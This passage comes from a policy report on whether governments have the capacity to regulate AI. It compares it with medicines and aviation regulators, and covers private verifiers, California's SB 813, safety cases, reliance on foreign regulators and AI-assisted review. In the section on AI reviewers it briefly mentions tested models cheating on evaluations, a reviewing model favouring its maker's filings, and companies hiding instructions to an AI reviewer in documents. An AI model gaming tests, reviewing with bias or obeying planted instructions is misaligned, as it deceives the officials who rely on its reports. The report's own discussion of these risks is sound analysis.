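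A level applies only to the products that the team assessed. WHO has listed Tanzania at level 3 for medicines and Viet Nam at level 3 for vaccines. Countries can also lose a level. South Africa reached level 3 for vaccines in 2022 and had to pass a new assessment to keep it, as SAHPRA's *South Africa Maintains WHO Maturity Level 3 (ML3) for Vaccine Regulation* (2026) reports.

### How many countries reach level 3

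At the end of 2025, 62 of WHO's 194 member states had a regulator at level 3 or above, according to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026). Kazakhstan joined them in April 2026 (WHO, 2026) and Mozambique in August (WHO, *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*, 2026), bringing the total to at least 64, or about a third of member states.

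Not all of the other two-thirds have been shown to be weak. WHO's *Prequalification of health products* (2026) states that 70 percent of countries, or about 136, have inadequate or weak systems for overseeing medicines and vaccines. But WHO has supported assessments in only 98 countries since 2016, so at least 38 of the 136 haven't had one in that time. Most of these unassessed systems are probably weak.

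Of the 62 countries at the top, only 19 qualified through the benchmarking tool. The other 43 count because WHO recognises their regulators, fully or provisionally, as "listed authorities" that other countries can trust. By the end of 2025, 38 countries had full recognition, all high-income except Indonesia. Some of these regulators went through a shortened evaluation, so rich and poor countries haven't all had the same evaluation.

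Low-income countries do much worse. Of the 31 on an older OECD list, only four (13 percent) have reached level 3: Ethiopia, Mozambique, Rwanda and Tanzania. Tanzania has since moved up an income group. Of the six other African countries at level 3, Egypt, Ghana, Nigeria, Senegal and Zimbabwe are lower-middle-income and South Africa is upper-middle-income.

Income doesn't fully determine a regulator's capacity, though. Rwanda and Ethiopia have reached level 3, while Kenya and Botswana, both richer, had not by August 2026. A poor country can evidently build a competent medicines regulator if its government prioritizes it, but few have done so.

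Progress is also slow. Two countries reached level 3 in 2023, three in 2024 and one in 2025. At that average of two a year, the remaining 130 would take 65 years to reach it. This is a crude projection, and some of the 130 are small states that may never want a full regulator of their own.

### Reports of side effects

Side-effect reporting is the closest thing in medicine to incident reporting for AI. Nearly every country has a system for it, at least formally, since 182 belong to WHO's international monitoring programme. But only 20 have reached level 3 or 4 for this function, and that count probably excludes most of the rich countries with listed authorities.

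WHO counted 3.2 million new reports in its global database in 2025. The Americas sent about 1,678,000 of them and the African region about 82,000. Each region has somewhat more than a billion people, so the rates are roughly 1,600 and 65 reports per million.

*Global Patterns of Adverse Drug Reactions Over a Decade* (Aagaard et al., 2012) provides the most useful comparison by income group, though its data cover only 2000 to 2009. High-income countries sent between 3 and 613 reports per million people a year, and low-income countries sent between 0 and 21. The ranges overlap because some high-income countries reported very little. The database contains only the reports that countries choose to share. China collects more than two million reports a year, yet the Western Pacific region, which includes China, sent about 269,000 in 2025.

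The low rates come partly from a shortage of people to train hospital staff to recognise side effects, persuade them to report them, and tell them what came of earlier reports. A lack of analysts doesn't explain the rates. At the African region's average rate, a country of 50 million people would produce about 3,300 reports a year, which one analyst could read in a year at half an hour each. Some of the gap has nothing to do with the regulator, because people in poor countries also take fewer medicines and see fewer doctors.

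Requiring reports from only a few frontier developers would avoid much of this problem, since officials know who has to report. The problem would largely remain if every hospital, bank or school that uses AI had to report, and a government with few staff could easily take a lack of reports as a sign of safety.

### What ICAO's audits measure

ICAO's auditors work through a long list of questions, 790 in the edition they used from 2022 to 2024. A state's score is simple:

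score = satisfactory answers ÷ questions that apply × 100

If 700 questions apply to a state and auditors mark 500 of them as satisfactory, the state scores 71 percent. The questions fall under eight "critical elements". The table gives the average scores for 159 states, as reported in ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*.

| Element | What the state needs | 2014 | 2024 |
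|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | A law that gives inspectors access and powers | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| Operating regulations | Detailed rules that match ICAO's standards | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| State system | An authority with enough staff and money | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| Technical personnel | Minimum qualifications, training and training records | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| Guidance and tools | Manuals, equipment and safety information | 63.8 | 71.7 |
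| Licensing | Checks before anyone may fly, repair or train | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| Surveillance | Continuing inspections | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| Resolving safety issues | Getting problems fixed, by penalties if necessary | 55.1 | 57.1 |

The overall average rose from 62.5 to 68.7 percent over the decade, and ICAO put it at 69 percent for 2025. Governments score lowest on resolving safety issues, and that score has improved least, by two points in ten years. A government can pass a law or write a manual without upsetting anyone, but grounding an airline until it fixes a fault is much harder.

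The "technical personnel" element improved most, but it mainly covers whether a state sets qualifications and trains the people it has. Whether it has enough of them comes under "state system". According to ICAO, 45 percent of states don't ensure that their authorities can attract and keep enough qualified technical staff, partly because the industry pays more. AI regulators have the same problem, which persists in aviation after decades of work on it.

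The audits also found that 55 percent of states still have no accident and incident database fit for proper analysis, and that many states publish statistics without analysing them further. Fewer than a quarter of states have a full training programme for their accident investigators.

### Laws and enforcement by region

ICAO publishes averages by region, not income group, but most countries in its two sub-Saharan regions are low- or lower-middle-income, and most in its European region are high-income. The first column of figures is a simple average of the eight elements. For the global figures, this average is within a point of the result from ICAO's own method.

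| ICAO region, 2024 | All eight | Aviation law | Technical personnel | Resolving safety issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and North Atlantic | 77 | 85 | 67 | 70 |
| Middle East | 75 | 84 | 63 | 61 |
| South America | 73 | 78 | 66 | 64 |
| North and Central America, Caribbean | 66 | 75 | 64 | 57 |
| Asia and Pacific | 66 | 69 | 57 | 57 |
| Western and Central Africa | 63 | 83 | 61 | 36 |
| Eastern and Southern Africa | 61 | 74 | 60 | 38 |

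The best evidence in either field that poorer states can copy a rule long before they can enforce it comes from aviation in Western and Central Africa. The region has almost caught up with Europe on aviation law and is only six points behind on technical personnel, but its score for resolving safety issues is about half of Europe's. Over the decade, its score for law rose by 15 points and its score for resolving safety issues by seven.

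Some states write technical guidance that mirrors ICAO's audit questions instead of telling inspectors what to check, which may raise their audit scores without improving safety. Old results also stay in the average scores because no result expires yet. ICAO's *Insight* (2026) reports 20 audits and other activities in 2025. At that pace, each of ICAO's 193 member states would get one about every ten years.

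Capacity can decline too. ICAO has audited 89 states more than once under the current system. The scores of 50 rose by an average of about 21 points, and those of the other 39 fell by an average of about 15.

### How long it takes to build a regulator

| Country | Medicines authority created | Reached level 3 | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 1993 | 2022 | 29 |
| Ghana | 1997 | 2020 | 23 |
| Tanzania | 2003 | 2018 | 15 |
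| Rwanda | 2018 | 2024 | 6 |

These are upper limits, because WHO introduced the present levels only around 2016 and an authority might have met the standard for level 3 before then.

Tanzania replaced its pharmacy board with a food and drugs authority in 2003, and the authority's testing laboratory met WHO's standard by 2011. From 2012 the authority helped lead an East African programme, funded by the Gates Foundation and other donors, in which experts from several countries review medicines together. According to WHO, these joint reviews have recommended 158 products since 2015. Tanzanian staff learned partly by working on real applications with colleagues from other agencies. Fees from the companies it regulates gave the authority a steady income. WHO's levels don't specify a headcount or budget, so they don't show how many people a country needs to reach level 3.

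Rwanda was faster, probably in part because the German company BioNTech had chosen Kigali for a vaccine factory, and both the government and European donors wanted a regulator able to oversee it.

Outside help for regulators isn't very expensive. A coalition of donors and agencies that WHO coordinates has put more than $125 million into medicines regulators in 38 countries. That is about $3.3 million per country, which a frontier AI developer can spend on computing in a day or so. But this help is becoming less certain. The WHO department that runs the programme lost 35 experienced staff because of aid cuts in 2025.

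An established regulator can improve much faster than a new one. LogistAfrica's *Nigeria* reports that the country's aviation score rose from 70 percent in 2023 to 91 percent in April 2026. The second score came from a follow-up visit to check whether Nigeria had fixed the problems that auditors found earlier. Nigeria had a list of faults and people who knew how to correct them, both of which a new AI office would lack.

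### How well the comparison fits AI

Medicines and aviation regulators are easier to build than AI regulators because they can work from settled standards. Tanzania's reviewers could learn established methods from people who had used them for years, and ICAO can ask 790 questions because its members have agreed on most of the answers. The first AI regulators have to develop their methods while they regulate. Six years is therefore an optimistic estimate for building an AI office that has to judge frontier models, even with Rwanda's level of support.

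AI models are harder to regulate than medicines in some ways and easier in others. An inspector can test a batch of tablets or stop it at the border, while a model reaches users over the internet from servers in another country. But a medicines regulator has to watch a huge number of factories, importers and pharmacies, and WHO estimates that one in ten medicines in low- and middle-income countries may be substandard or fake. Only a few companies make frontier models. A thorough test of a model in one country is also useful in most others, so AI regulators could rely on each other's decisions, as many medicines authorities already do.

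AI is harder to regulate because it changes so quickly. Airliners of the same type fly for decades, so an inspector's training stays useful, but a frontier model may be out of date within months. WHO already warns that many countries lack the specific skills needed for new and more complex medical products, which change far more slowly than AI.

Governments have also had stronger reasons to invest in aviation oversight than they now have to invest in AI oversight. If a country's aviation authority falls below ICAO's standards, the United States can stop that country's airlines from starting new routes to the US, and the EU can ban them from its airspace. Countries with weak AI regulators face no comparable penalty.

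WHO's level 3 requires a medicines regulator to perform all its functions reasonably well, from overseeing clinical trials to laboratory testing, whereas a government can choose an AI rule that needs only one or two skills. Probably more than the one-third of countries at level 3 could manage a narrow AI rule, such as a duty to report incidents, provided that they don't also have to force a foreign developer to fix the problems reported.

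## Delegating, borrowing or automating regulatory capacity

A government that can't wait six years or more for a competent regulator can try to regulate with less capacity of its own. It can license private bodies to do the work, make developers prove that their models are safe, rely on another state's assessments, or give some of the work to AI.

### Licensing private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that the government set the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license several private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to pay one of these regulators to oversee it, but could choose which one and switch. The regulators could pay market salaries, and competition would give them a reason to invent better methods. The government would mainly have to check whether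 each regulator gets results.

A government can feasibly check results for common harms, but doing so for rare disasters is very hard. Suppose a lax regulator's clients have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a strict regulator's clients have a 0.5 percent chance. After five years, the lax regulator would have a clean record about 90 percent of the time (0.98^5 ≈ 0.90). The government would have to judge the two regulators by their methods instead, which requires the kind of experts the scheme was supposed to let it do without.

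Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, offers a voluntary version for frontier developers:

1. A public commission licenses private bodies that have technical skill and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer can choose to join one of them. The private body publishes safety standards and audits the developer once a year.
3. In return, people harmed when a customer misuses the developer's model can't sue the developer for damages, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
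4. The commission reviews the private bodies periodically. If it revokes a body's licence, every developer which that body certified loses its legal protection.

The fourth step is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient body, since a disaster caused by one client could strip all the others of their protection. Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and it may be too blunt to use. If one body certified three of the five leading developers, a commission would hesitate to revoke its licence, because doing so would expose all three to lawsuits, including any that had done nothing wrong.

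The commission could be small, because it wouldn't write detailed rules or test models. But it would have to judge whether an applicant is technically able to certify a frontier developer, and later whether that applicant had been negligent. Ball acknowledges that the private bodies would probably recruit from the AI industry, and suggests making recruits sell their shares or capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. So the private bodies, rather than the government, would have the difficulty of finding independent experts.

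### What California made of the idea

California's SB 813 began as something close to Ball's proposal and became much weaker over 18 months.

| Version | What the state would do | What a developer would get |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The Attorney General approves private certifiers | A defence against claims for injury or property damage |
| May 2025 | The same | A presumption that it took reasonable care, which a victim could rebut |
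| June 2026 | A seven-member commission writes safety standards and sets criteria for verifiers | A chance to show that its system exceeds the legal minimum |
| Signed in September 2026 | An existing agency sets criteria for verifiers by January 2028 | An audit that a court can take into account |

The bill's first version gave the state a hard job and few means of doing it. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the Attorney General would have had to judge whether each certifier's plan reduced risk acceptably, but couldn't change the plan. Certifiers would have audited their own independence. The bill's sponsor, the organisation Fathom, thought only a handful of bodies, including itself, had the expertise to qualify. Ball was a fellow at Fathom at the time.

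The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes the state's Chamber of Commerce, which objected to the later commission because no seven people could know enough to judge audit methods in medicine, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. The committee suggested adding staff or expert working groups. In August the legislature instead removed the commission and kept the working groups.

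Even with the commission removed, the state still needs expertise. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants have to tell the Government Operations Agency which benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and someone at the agency will have to know whether they are any good. The Business Software Alliance (2026), which opposed the bill and whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, rightly objected that it requires no minimum experience, no record of similar work and no independent check of an applicant's methods.

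Companies don't have to hire a verifier, and those that do can choose and pay their own, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That is better than having no restrictions, but it keeps the main weakness of Gujarat's old audit system, in which companies chose and paid their own auditors. Stein and colleagues recommend funding auditors through a mix of public money and industry fees, which would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

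Delegation also costs the state money. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, according to CalMatters. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that, under an earlier version of the bill, enrolling auditors and handling complaints about them would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The upper figure equals CAISSI's annual budget.

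Virginia has ordered a study of how to license verifiers, which could lead to a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but California may have only just published its criteria for verifiers by then.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated much of its aircraft certification work to manufacturers' own employees. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office reported that such delegates did more than 90 percent of the agency's certification work. This gives the FAA access to people who know the aircraft better than any official could, and American airlines had very few fatal accidents in the decade before the 737 MAX crashes.

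Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. In the early design, it could move the horizontal part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at low speeds, where a single faulty sensor could trigger it. Boeing didn't make sure that the FAA's safety engineers knew about the changes. After classing the system as low-risk, the FAA had handed Boeing more of the work of approving it. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

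The FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had about 45 staff, while about 1,500 Boeing employees were authorised to act for the agency. In 2020, a House committee found that some of these employees had known of problems with the 737 MAX and not told the FAA. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39 percent of those who replied said they had felt undue pressure. Understaffing was not the only problem, since the committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour.

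The FAA had strong legal powers and decades of experience. Its main mistake was in deciding which parts of the aircraft it could safely leave to Boeing, a decision it couldn't make well without understanding the software. An AI regulator would have to make the same kind of decision with less knowledge. If it left cybersecurity tests to a private verifier because it thought a model was harmless, it might never learn that the model had changed.

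Private verifiers would at least be separate companies, unlike the FAA's delegates, who worked for Boeing. Ending delegation is hardly an option in aviation. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in March 2019 that doing so would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Congress kept the system but tightened it in 2020, and the FAA must now examine the assumptions behind a critical design feature before delegating work on it.

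### Safety cases

A government can also leave the developer to gather the evidence. A safety case is a company's structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear regulators require safety cases, and Britain requires them for offshore oil platforms. Belfield suggests that AI developers submit one before a large training run, covering the abilities they expect the model to have, their security and their plans for testing. Outside assessors could comment on it at first, and developers might later need a regulator's approval.

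This suits a field that changes quickly, because officials don't have to predict every danger or write a rule for each one. The developer also pays for the tests. Officials can reject an incomplete argument without proving that the model is dangerous, much as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several ways a developer could support a claim that its model won't help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer might argue that the model lacks the ability, that safeguards would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to help. The developer then has to break the argument into smaller claims and provide evidence for each.

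A reviewer still has to judge how these claims fit together. Three safeguards that each fail once in 100 attempts will all fail together once in a million attempts if their failures are independent, but once in 100 if the same trick defeats all three. A developer that wrongly assumes independence can measure each safeguard correctly and still understate the risk by a factor of 10,000. The reviewer also has to notice dangers that the document leaves out.

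A safety case gives little protection if nobody reads it properly. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left about 40 percent of the hazards in the aircraft's safety case "open" and about 30 percent "unclassified". The independent adviser and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it anyway. A careful clerk could have found the unfinished entries, but it would have taken an engineer to see that the safety case was also wrong to rate fuel system leaks as improbable.

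An AI office could therefore have generalists check that a safety case is complete and consistent, but it would need technical staff to challenge the argument, and the power to demand more tests. Experts consulted by Stein and colleagues thought evaluating a model might take 47 to 430 person-months. The office would save most of that time only if it trusted the developer's results or paid someone to repeat a few of them.

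### Relying on another regulator

Medicines regulators save a lot of work through reliance, basing a decision on the assessment of another regulator they trust. The first regulator reviews the medicine and, if the company agrees, shares its full report. The second checks that the product is the same, considers local differences such as heat and storage, and makes its own decision. Under WHO's procedure for medicines it has already assessed, national regulators aim to decide within 90 days. Singapore has a fast route for drugs approved by two of its chosen foreign regulators.

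Reliance could save even more work in AI, because a developer usually offers much the same model everywhere. If two officials spent a week on another regulator's report on each of 20 models a year, the work would take 40 person-weeks, less than one full-time job. The licensing office described earlier would need about 53 reviewers for the same 20 models.

Countries can also pool their experts in a regional body. The African Medicines Agency is meant to coordinate joint reviews and support national regulators, which still decide which medicines can be sold in their countries. The African Union adopted the treaty creating the agency in 2019, it took effect in 2021, and the agency got its first director-general in 2025. If a regional AI body took that long to appoint a director, developers would release several generations of models in the meantime.

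AI has a looser arrangement, an international network of government AI institutes that began in 2024. Its members compare testing methods and run joint exercises, including one that checked models' safeguards in ten languages, among them Swahili. This work helps small institutes learn, but the network doesn't approve models, so members have no common decision to rely on.

### When the lead regulator is weak, closed or political

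The 737 MAX also shows the risk of relying on another country's regulator. The aircraft that crashed belonged to Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines, and both countries had relied largely on the FAA's certification. After the second crash, China and the EU grounded the MAX before the United States did, and European and Canadian regulators made their own checks before letting it fly again. A small state could follow these regulators instead of the FAA because aviation has several strong ones. AI has perhaps three public bodies worth relying on, and of these only the EU's AI Office can give orders to developers.

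A regulator's findings are of little use to other governments if it keeps them secret. Kenya's government can't base a decision on CAISI's unpublished reports, and UK AISI can share results only for models that developers let it test. A small state could ask developers to release the full evaluation, as drug companies do, as a condition of doing business there, but a developer might give up a small market rather than agree.

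Political direction is harder to detect. If the White House delayed a finding about a favoured company, other countries would see only that CAISI had published no warning. Even an honest regulator may not test for the risks that concern other countries. Kenya can learn little about whether a model gives dangerous medical advice in Swahili from an American test of whether it could attack the US power grid.

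A state that relies on a foreign regulator needs a few people who can read a technical report and see what the tests covered, its own incident reports, and the legal power to depart from the lead regulator's decision. Requiring two foreign assessments, as Singapore does for its fast route, would reduce the risk of following one bad regulator, though in AI both assessments might have used the same tests.

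A small state sometimes benefits without doing anything. If the EU's AI Office makes a developer fix a model, the developer may well release the fixed version everywhere. But it could also keep selling the old version outside the EU, and a country without testers might not notice.

### The Finland–Norway initiative

Small states have good reason to want an evaluator that no single government controls. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway jointly issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region have access to "trusted evaluation". They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards,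 enable verification, and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

The first signatories came from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and from the European Commission. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reports that the number of countries had reached 26 four days later, but that the United States and China had not joined.

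The call leaves out who would pay for the institution, how many people it would employ, and whether it could inspect anything. "Enable verification" might mean sending inspectors, or just publishing a method for others to use. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that Norway has since said it will make frontier AI safety the main focus of Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and an open letter summarised by Uuk asks the EU to support it. Teige's *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026) reports that in November Finland, other governments and several AI companies promised to check leading models for dangerous abilities and to warn each other when something goes badly wrong.

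A shared laboratory would be affordable. If 26 countries each paid $2 million a year, its budget would be $52 million, about two-thirds of UK AISI's and five times CAISSI's. It would have to recruit from the same small group of experts, although it could hire people of any nationality. It could test any model already on sale, but would need the developer's permission to test one before release.

Belfield describes how such a body could grow out of the network of AI institutes and gain more power. It would first run evaluations, then agree on safeguards, and eventually monitor whether countries follow them and inspect data centres. A country without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced chips. That is a strong incentive to join, but it depends on the United States, which controls the export of most of those chips. Ball saw no path to global governance of AI in 2025 and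 expected private bodies to work across borders more easily than governments. For a small state, a private verifier that several governments trust may be more realistic than an international inspectorate, at least for a few years.

### Giving the work to AI

Regulators are short of staff, and AI can do some kinds of work at almost any scale. Ball expects advanced AI to be "a breakthrough governance technology" that writes new tests and monitors whether companies follow the rules.

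AI is already well suited to reading. The US car safety regulator received 78,000 complaints in 2014. If they averaged 650 tokens each, they would total about 50 million tokens, which a model could read for about $250 at an illustrative price of $5 per million. It could read each complaint in full and look for similar ones. Medicines regulators have long used simpler software this way. Since 1998, the centre in Uppsala that runs WHO's database of side effects has used a statistical program to find combinations of drug and symptom that turn up more often than expected.

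Reviewing a developer's filing could work similarly. The model lists missing documents, calculates the training compute by both methods, compares the figures with earlier filings, and marks passages that contradict each other. An official then reads the marked passages and a random sample of the rest. AI can also run standard tests overnight, translate them into other languages, and search the record of a long test for signs of cheating by the tested model. An official can check most of this work fairly easily, for example by redoing a calculation or opening the page where the AI found a contradiction.

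The agency still has to do that checking. In 2025 the FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa to summarise side-effect reports and help with reviews. Within weeks, CNN reported that employees said Elsa sometimes cited studies that didn't exist.

Judging the quality of a safety plan is much harder to automate. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked AI models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60 percent of the time. The researchers estimated that humans would agree with the experts' choice 77 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the 60 percent is about plus or minus 10 points, so the best model may have done little better than chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near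 chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

GPT-6.2 Astra is the same model that broke into UK AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. A model can learn hacking by trial and error because it is obvious whether a break-in has worked, but it is harder to check whether one research proposal is better than another. A safety case usually contains more evidence than the proposals in TASTE and may be easier to judge. But both tasks require someone to decide whether an argument is convincing, and greater general ability hasn't yet made models reliable at that. The human figure suggests that even a qualified reviewer would disagree with the experts on nearly one pair in four.

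Using AI also threatens the office's independence, because the best models come from the companies it regulates. A model might rate its own maker's filings too favourably, or miss the same problems as the model that helped write the filing. A company could also hide instructions to the AI reviewer in its documents. The office could use models from several companies, or run an open-weight model on its own computers, although the best open models are some months behind the best closed ones.

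Officials would also have to repeat some of the AI's reviews to find out how often it is wrong. If AI reviewed 20 applications a year and officials redid a random four of them in full, at 120 person-weeks each, the office would need about 11 reviewers instead of 53. Those 11 would need to be at least as skilled as the 53, because they would decide how far to trust the AI on the other 16 applications.

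## Whether a lack of capacity is a reason against a rule

All these ways of reducing the need for regulators still leave some work that only skilled officials can do, so legislators will often have to vote on a rule that their government can't yet apply well. Some people see this as a reason to wait, while others think a government gets its experts by passing the rule. People also disagree about whether most countries need this capacity at all, since few countries have frontier developers.

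### Building capacity before passing the rule

The case for waiting goes like this:

1. A state that can't apply a rule can't make unwilling companies follow it.
2. Honest companies still pay to comply, which puts them at a disadvantage.
3. The public assumes that somebody is checking.
4. Officials with power over cases they can't judge are easy to capture or bribe.
5. The government should therefore build the capacity first.

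Guha and colleagues made a mild version of this argument, warning that a rule designed without considering whether it is feasible may be only for show, or even counterproductive. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) go further in *Looking Like a State*, which examines why decades of aid have done so little for weak governments and describes two ways reform can fail.

A weak organisation can keep its funding by copying the structures of successful ones, whether or not it does their work. This is called "isomorphic mimicry", a term from biology, where an edible butterfly survives by looking like one that birds avoid. In the Solomon Islands, foreign aid paid for a modern courthouse and jail after the violence of the early 2000s. Judges used the courthouse twice in its first year, the jail held a handful of inmates, and a backlog of 800 cases kept growing. An AI authority would be much the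 same if it had a strategy and a board but no staff who could test a model.

The other is "premature load bearing", which means giving an organisation tasks before it can carry them. In *Doing business in a deals world*, Kar, Pritchett and colleagues (2019) compare it to driving a heavy truck onto a half-built bridge. The truck doesn't get across, and the builders have to start again. On this view, an over-ambitious rule not only goes unenforced but also damages the agency. Officials who face an impossible law get used to making exceptions, and may go on making them for rules they could have enforced.

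Kar and colleagues compared the time a construction permit should legally take with the time companies said it took. Pritchett (2019), in *The 'big stuck' in state capability and premature load bearing*, reports that the legal process in Sudan in 2014 took 270 days, but 101 of the 108 companies surveyed had their permits within about two weeks, and the median was five days. Among countries that score 2 or less out of 10 for state capability, those with longer legal procedures had more of these quick permits. Pritchett interprets most of them as the result of private deals with officials.

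This comparison between countries can't show that stricter rules caused the deals. Quick permits can also be a sign of efficiency, since Malaysia has many of them too. But Ideas for India's *Unmaking 'Make in India'* (2020) reports a similar pattern within India, where worse-governed states give more companies fast licences.

A government that waits until it has enough capacity before adopting a rule may never adopt it. Pritchett and colleagues estimated how long weak states would need to match Singapore's capacity if they kept improving at their average pace since independence. On a scale from 1 to 10, Myanmar had gained 1.5 points in 60 years, or 0.025 a year, and was 7.5 points behind, so it would need 300 years. The average for the 15 weakest countries was 672 years. These projections are crude, but even a tenth of that time would be too long to wait.

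Copying can also work. Krause (2013), in *Of institutions and butterflies*, points out that Japan in the late nineteenth century copied its postal system from Britain, its police from France and its army from Prussia, with good results. Chile and Mexico borrowed ideas for their budget reforms and adapted them. Krause thinks copying does harm when a government is too fragmented to adapt what it copies and foreign consultants do the planning. In one study, seven of eight post-conflict countries tried to introduce multi-year budgeting, and only one succeeded.

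Pritchett and colleagues don't object to all copying either. They want every country to have a good vaccine as soon as possible. They worry about work in which many officials make judgements face to face, such as teaching or settling land disputes. Regulating frontier developers only partly fits that description. Each review takes a lot of judgement, but an office that reviews 20 models a year won't be overwhelmed by the volume. A rule covering every bank, school and clinic that uses AI is much more like Sudan's construction permits, and a state with few inspectors has a strong case for waiting before it adopts one.

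### Letting capacity follow the mandate

Supporters of acting early reply that waiting for capacity only postpones it:

1. Legislatures pay for work that a law requires, and seldom for experts with no official task.
2. Good people want jobs in which their findings have consequences, and they learn by handling real cases.
3. So passing the rule brings the capacity.

The favourite example is American food and drug regulation. Congress passed the Pure Food and Drugs Act in 1906 and gave the work to the Bureau of Chemistry in the Department of Agriculture, which later became the FDA. According to the FDA's *Harvey Washington Wiley*, a profile of the bureau's chief, its annual funds rose about sixfold, from $155,000 in 1906 to $963,780 in 1912. The bureau hired the first food and drug inspectors and moved into its own building. Wiley's staff grew more slowly, by about a third, from 110 to 146.

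But by then the bureau had been building its skills for more than twenty years. Wiley became chief chemist in the early 1880s, and in 1902 he got $5,000 to feed preservatives to human volunteers, who became famous as the "poison squad". The bureau also ran small regulatory programmes before the law existed, according to Carpenter's encyclopedia entry, *Pure Food and Drug Act*. Carpenter considers Wiley and the bureau the most important force behind the Act. According to the FDA profile, the bureau got the job ahead of the Commerce and Interior departments because of its scientific qualifications. In this case, some of the capacity came before the mandate and helped to bring it about.

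Coppin and High give a less flattering account in *The Politics of Purity*. They argue that Wiley was secretly allied with companies that would gain from regulation, and that the law helped him build up the bureau. If so, a mandate may make an agency grow in ways that suit its chief and its allies. The bureau also grew unevenly. The Act set no purity standards for food, which made it hard to enforce in some cases, and the FDA was still short of doctors when it reviewed thalidomide in 1960.

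Giving an agency a new duty doesn't guarantee that it will get the capacity to carry it out. In 2016, for example, Congress amended the chemicals law to require the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to decide whether each new chemical poses an unreasonable risk before anyone may manufacture it. The EPA's inspector general described this as "about a fivefold increase" in workload and found that staffing hadn't kept pace, according to the National Law Review.

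GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), an audit for Congress, found that the EPA had missed most of its deadlines since 2016. For the first ten existing chemicals, it finished the planning stage on time but missed all but one of the later deadlines. It typically met the legal 90-day limit for deciding on new chemicals less than 10 percent of the time. The auditors blamed poor workforce planning, among other things, and said that the EPA had struggled to recruit and train people.

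In October 2025 the EPA announced that a special team had cleared a large backlog of companies' notices about chemical risks, as Mondaq's *EPA Announces Clearance of Backlog of Chemical Risk Notifications* reports. The team read the notices and sent them to the right office, which is easier than judging whether a chemical is safe. An AI office could probably also catch up on sorting incident reports long before it caught up on reviewing models.

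An agency can also grow without a mandate. The UK's AI Security Institute regulates nobody, but it has more technical staff than the EU's AI Office. Supporters of early laws can answer that an institute without a statute is easy to neglect, as the decline of the US government's testing centre suggests. Both points seem right. A mandate gives an agency a claim on money and some protection, but the EPA's experience suggests that the legislature also has to provide the posts and make it possible to fill them.

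### Leaving frontier models to a few states

Perhaps most governments don't need to settle this, because the frontier developers are somewhere else:

1. The most dangerous models come from a handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China.
2. The governments of those countries can make the companies control the dangers.
3. A model that is safe in one country is safe in the others.
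4. So the rest of the world needs little capacity for frontier AI.

Caputo explains that rules aimed at a few rich companies keep the burden off users and off firms that can't bear it. Targeting so few companies would fail if many more reached the frontier, as Caputo feared, but so far a small group has stayed ahead.

Open-weight models are a problem for the second step, because the developer's home government can't recall the copies. If the best open models are, for example, nine months behind the best closed ones, safeguards on a closed model keep a dangerous ability out of general reach for only about nine months.

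A government in Kampala can't recall open-weight models, even if it has excellent model testers. It would get more protection from up-to-date software in its hospitals and banks, and from doctors who quickly notice an unusual outbreak. Open-weight models therefore give every state a reason to prepare for misuse, which takes a different kind of capacity from evaluating models.

Harms that arise where people use a model are a more serious problem for the argument. Whether a Nigerian lender's software refuses loans unfairly depends on the lender's data and customers, and an evaluator in London or Washington will probably never see either. Caputo notes that frontier rules usually supplement others, in areas such as housing and consumer protection, that deal with discrimination and exploitation. Where sector regulators are weak, that protection is missing, and better control of frontier developers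 won't replace it.

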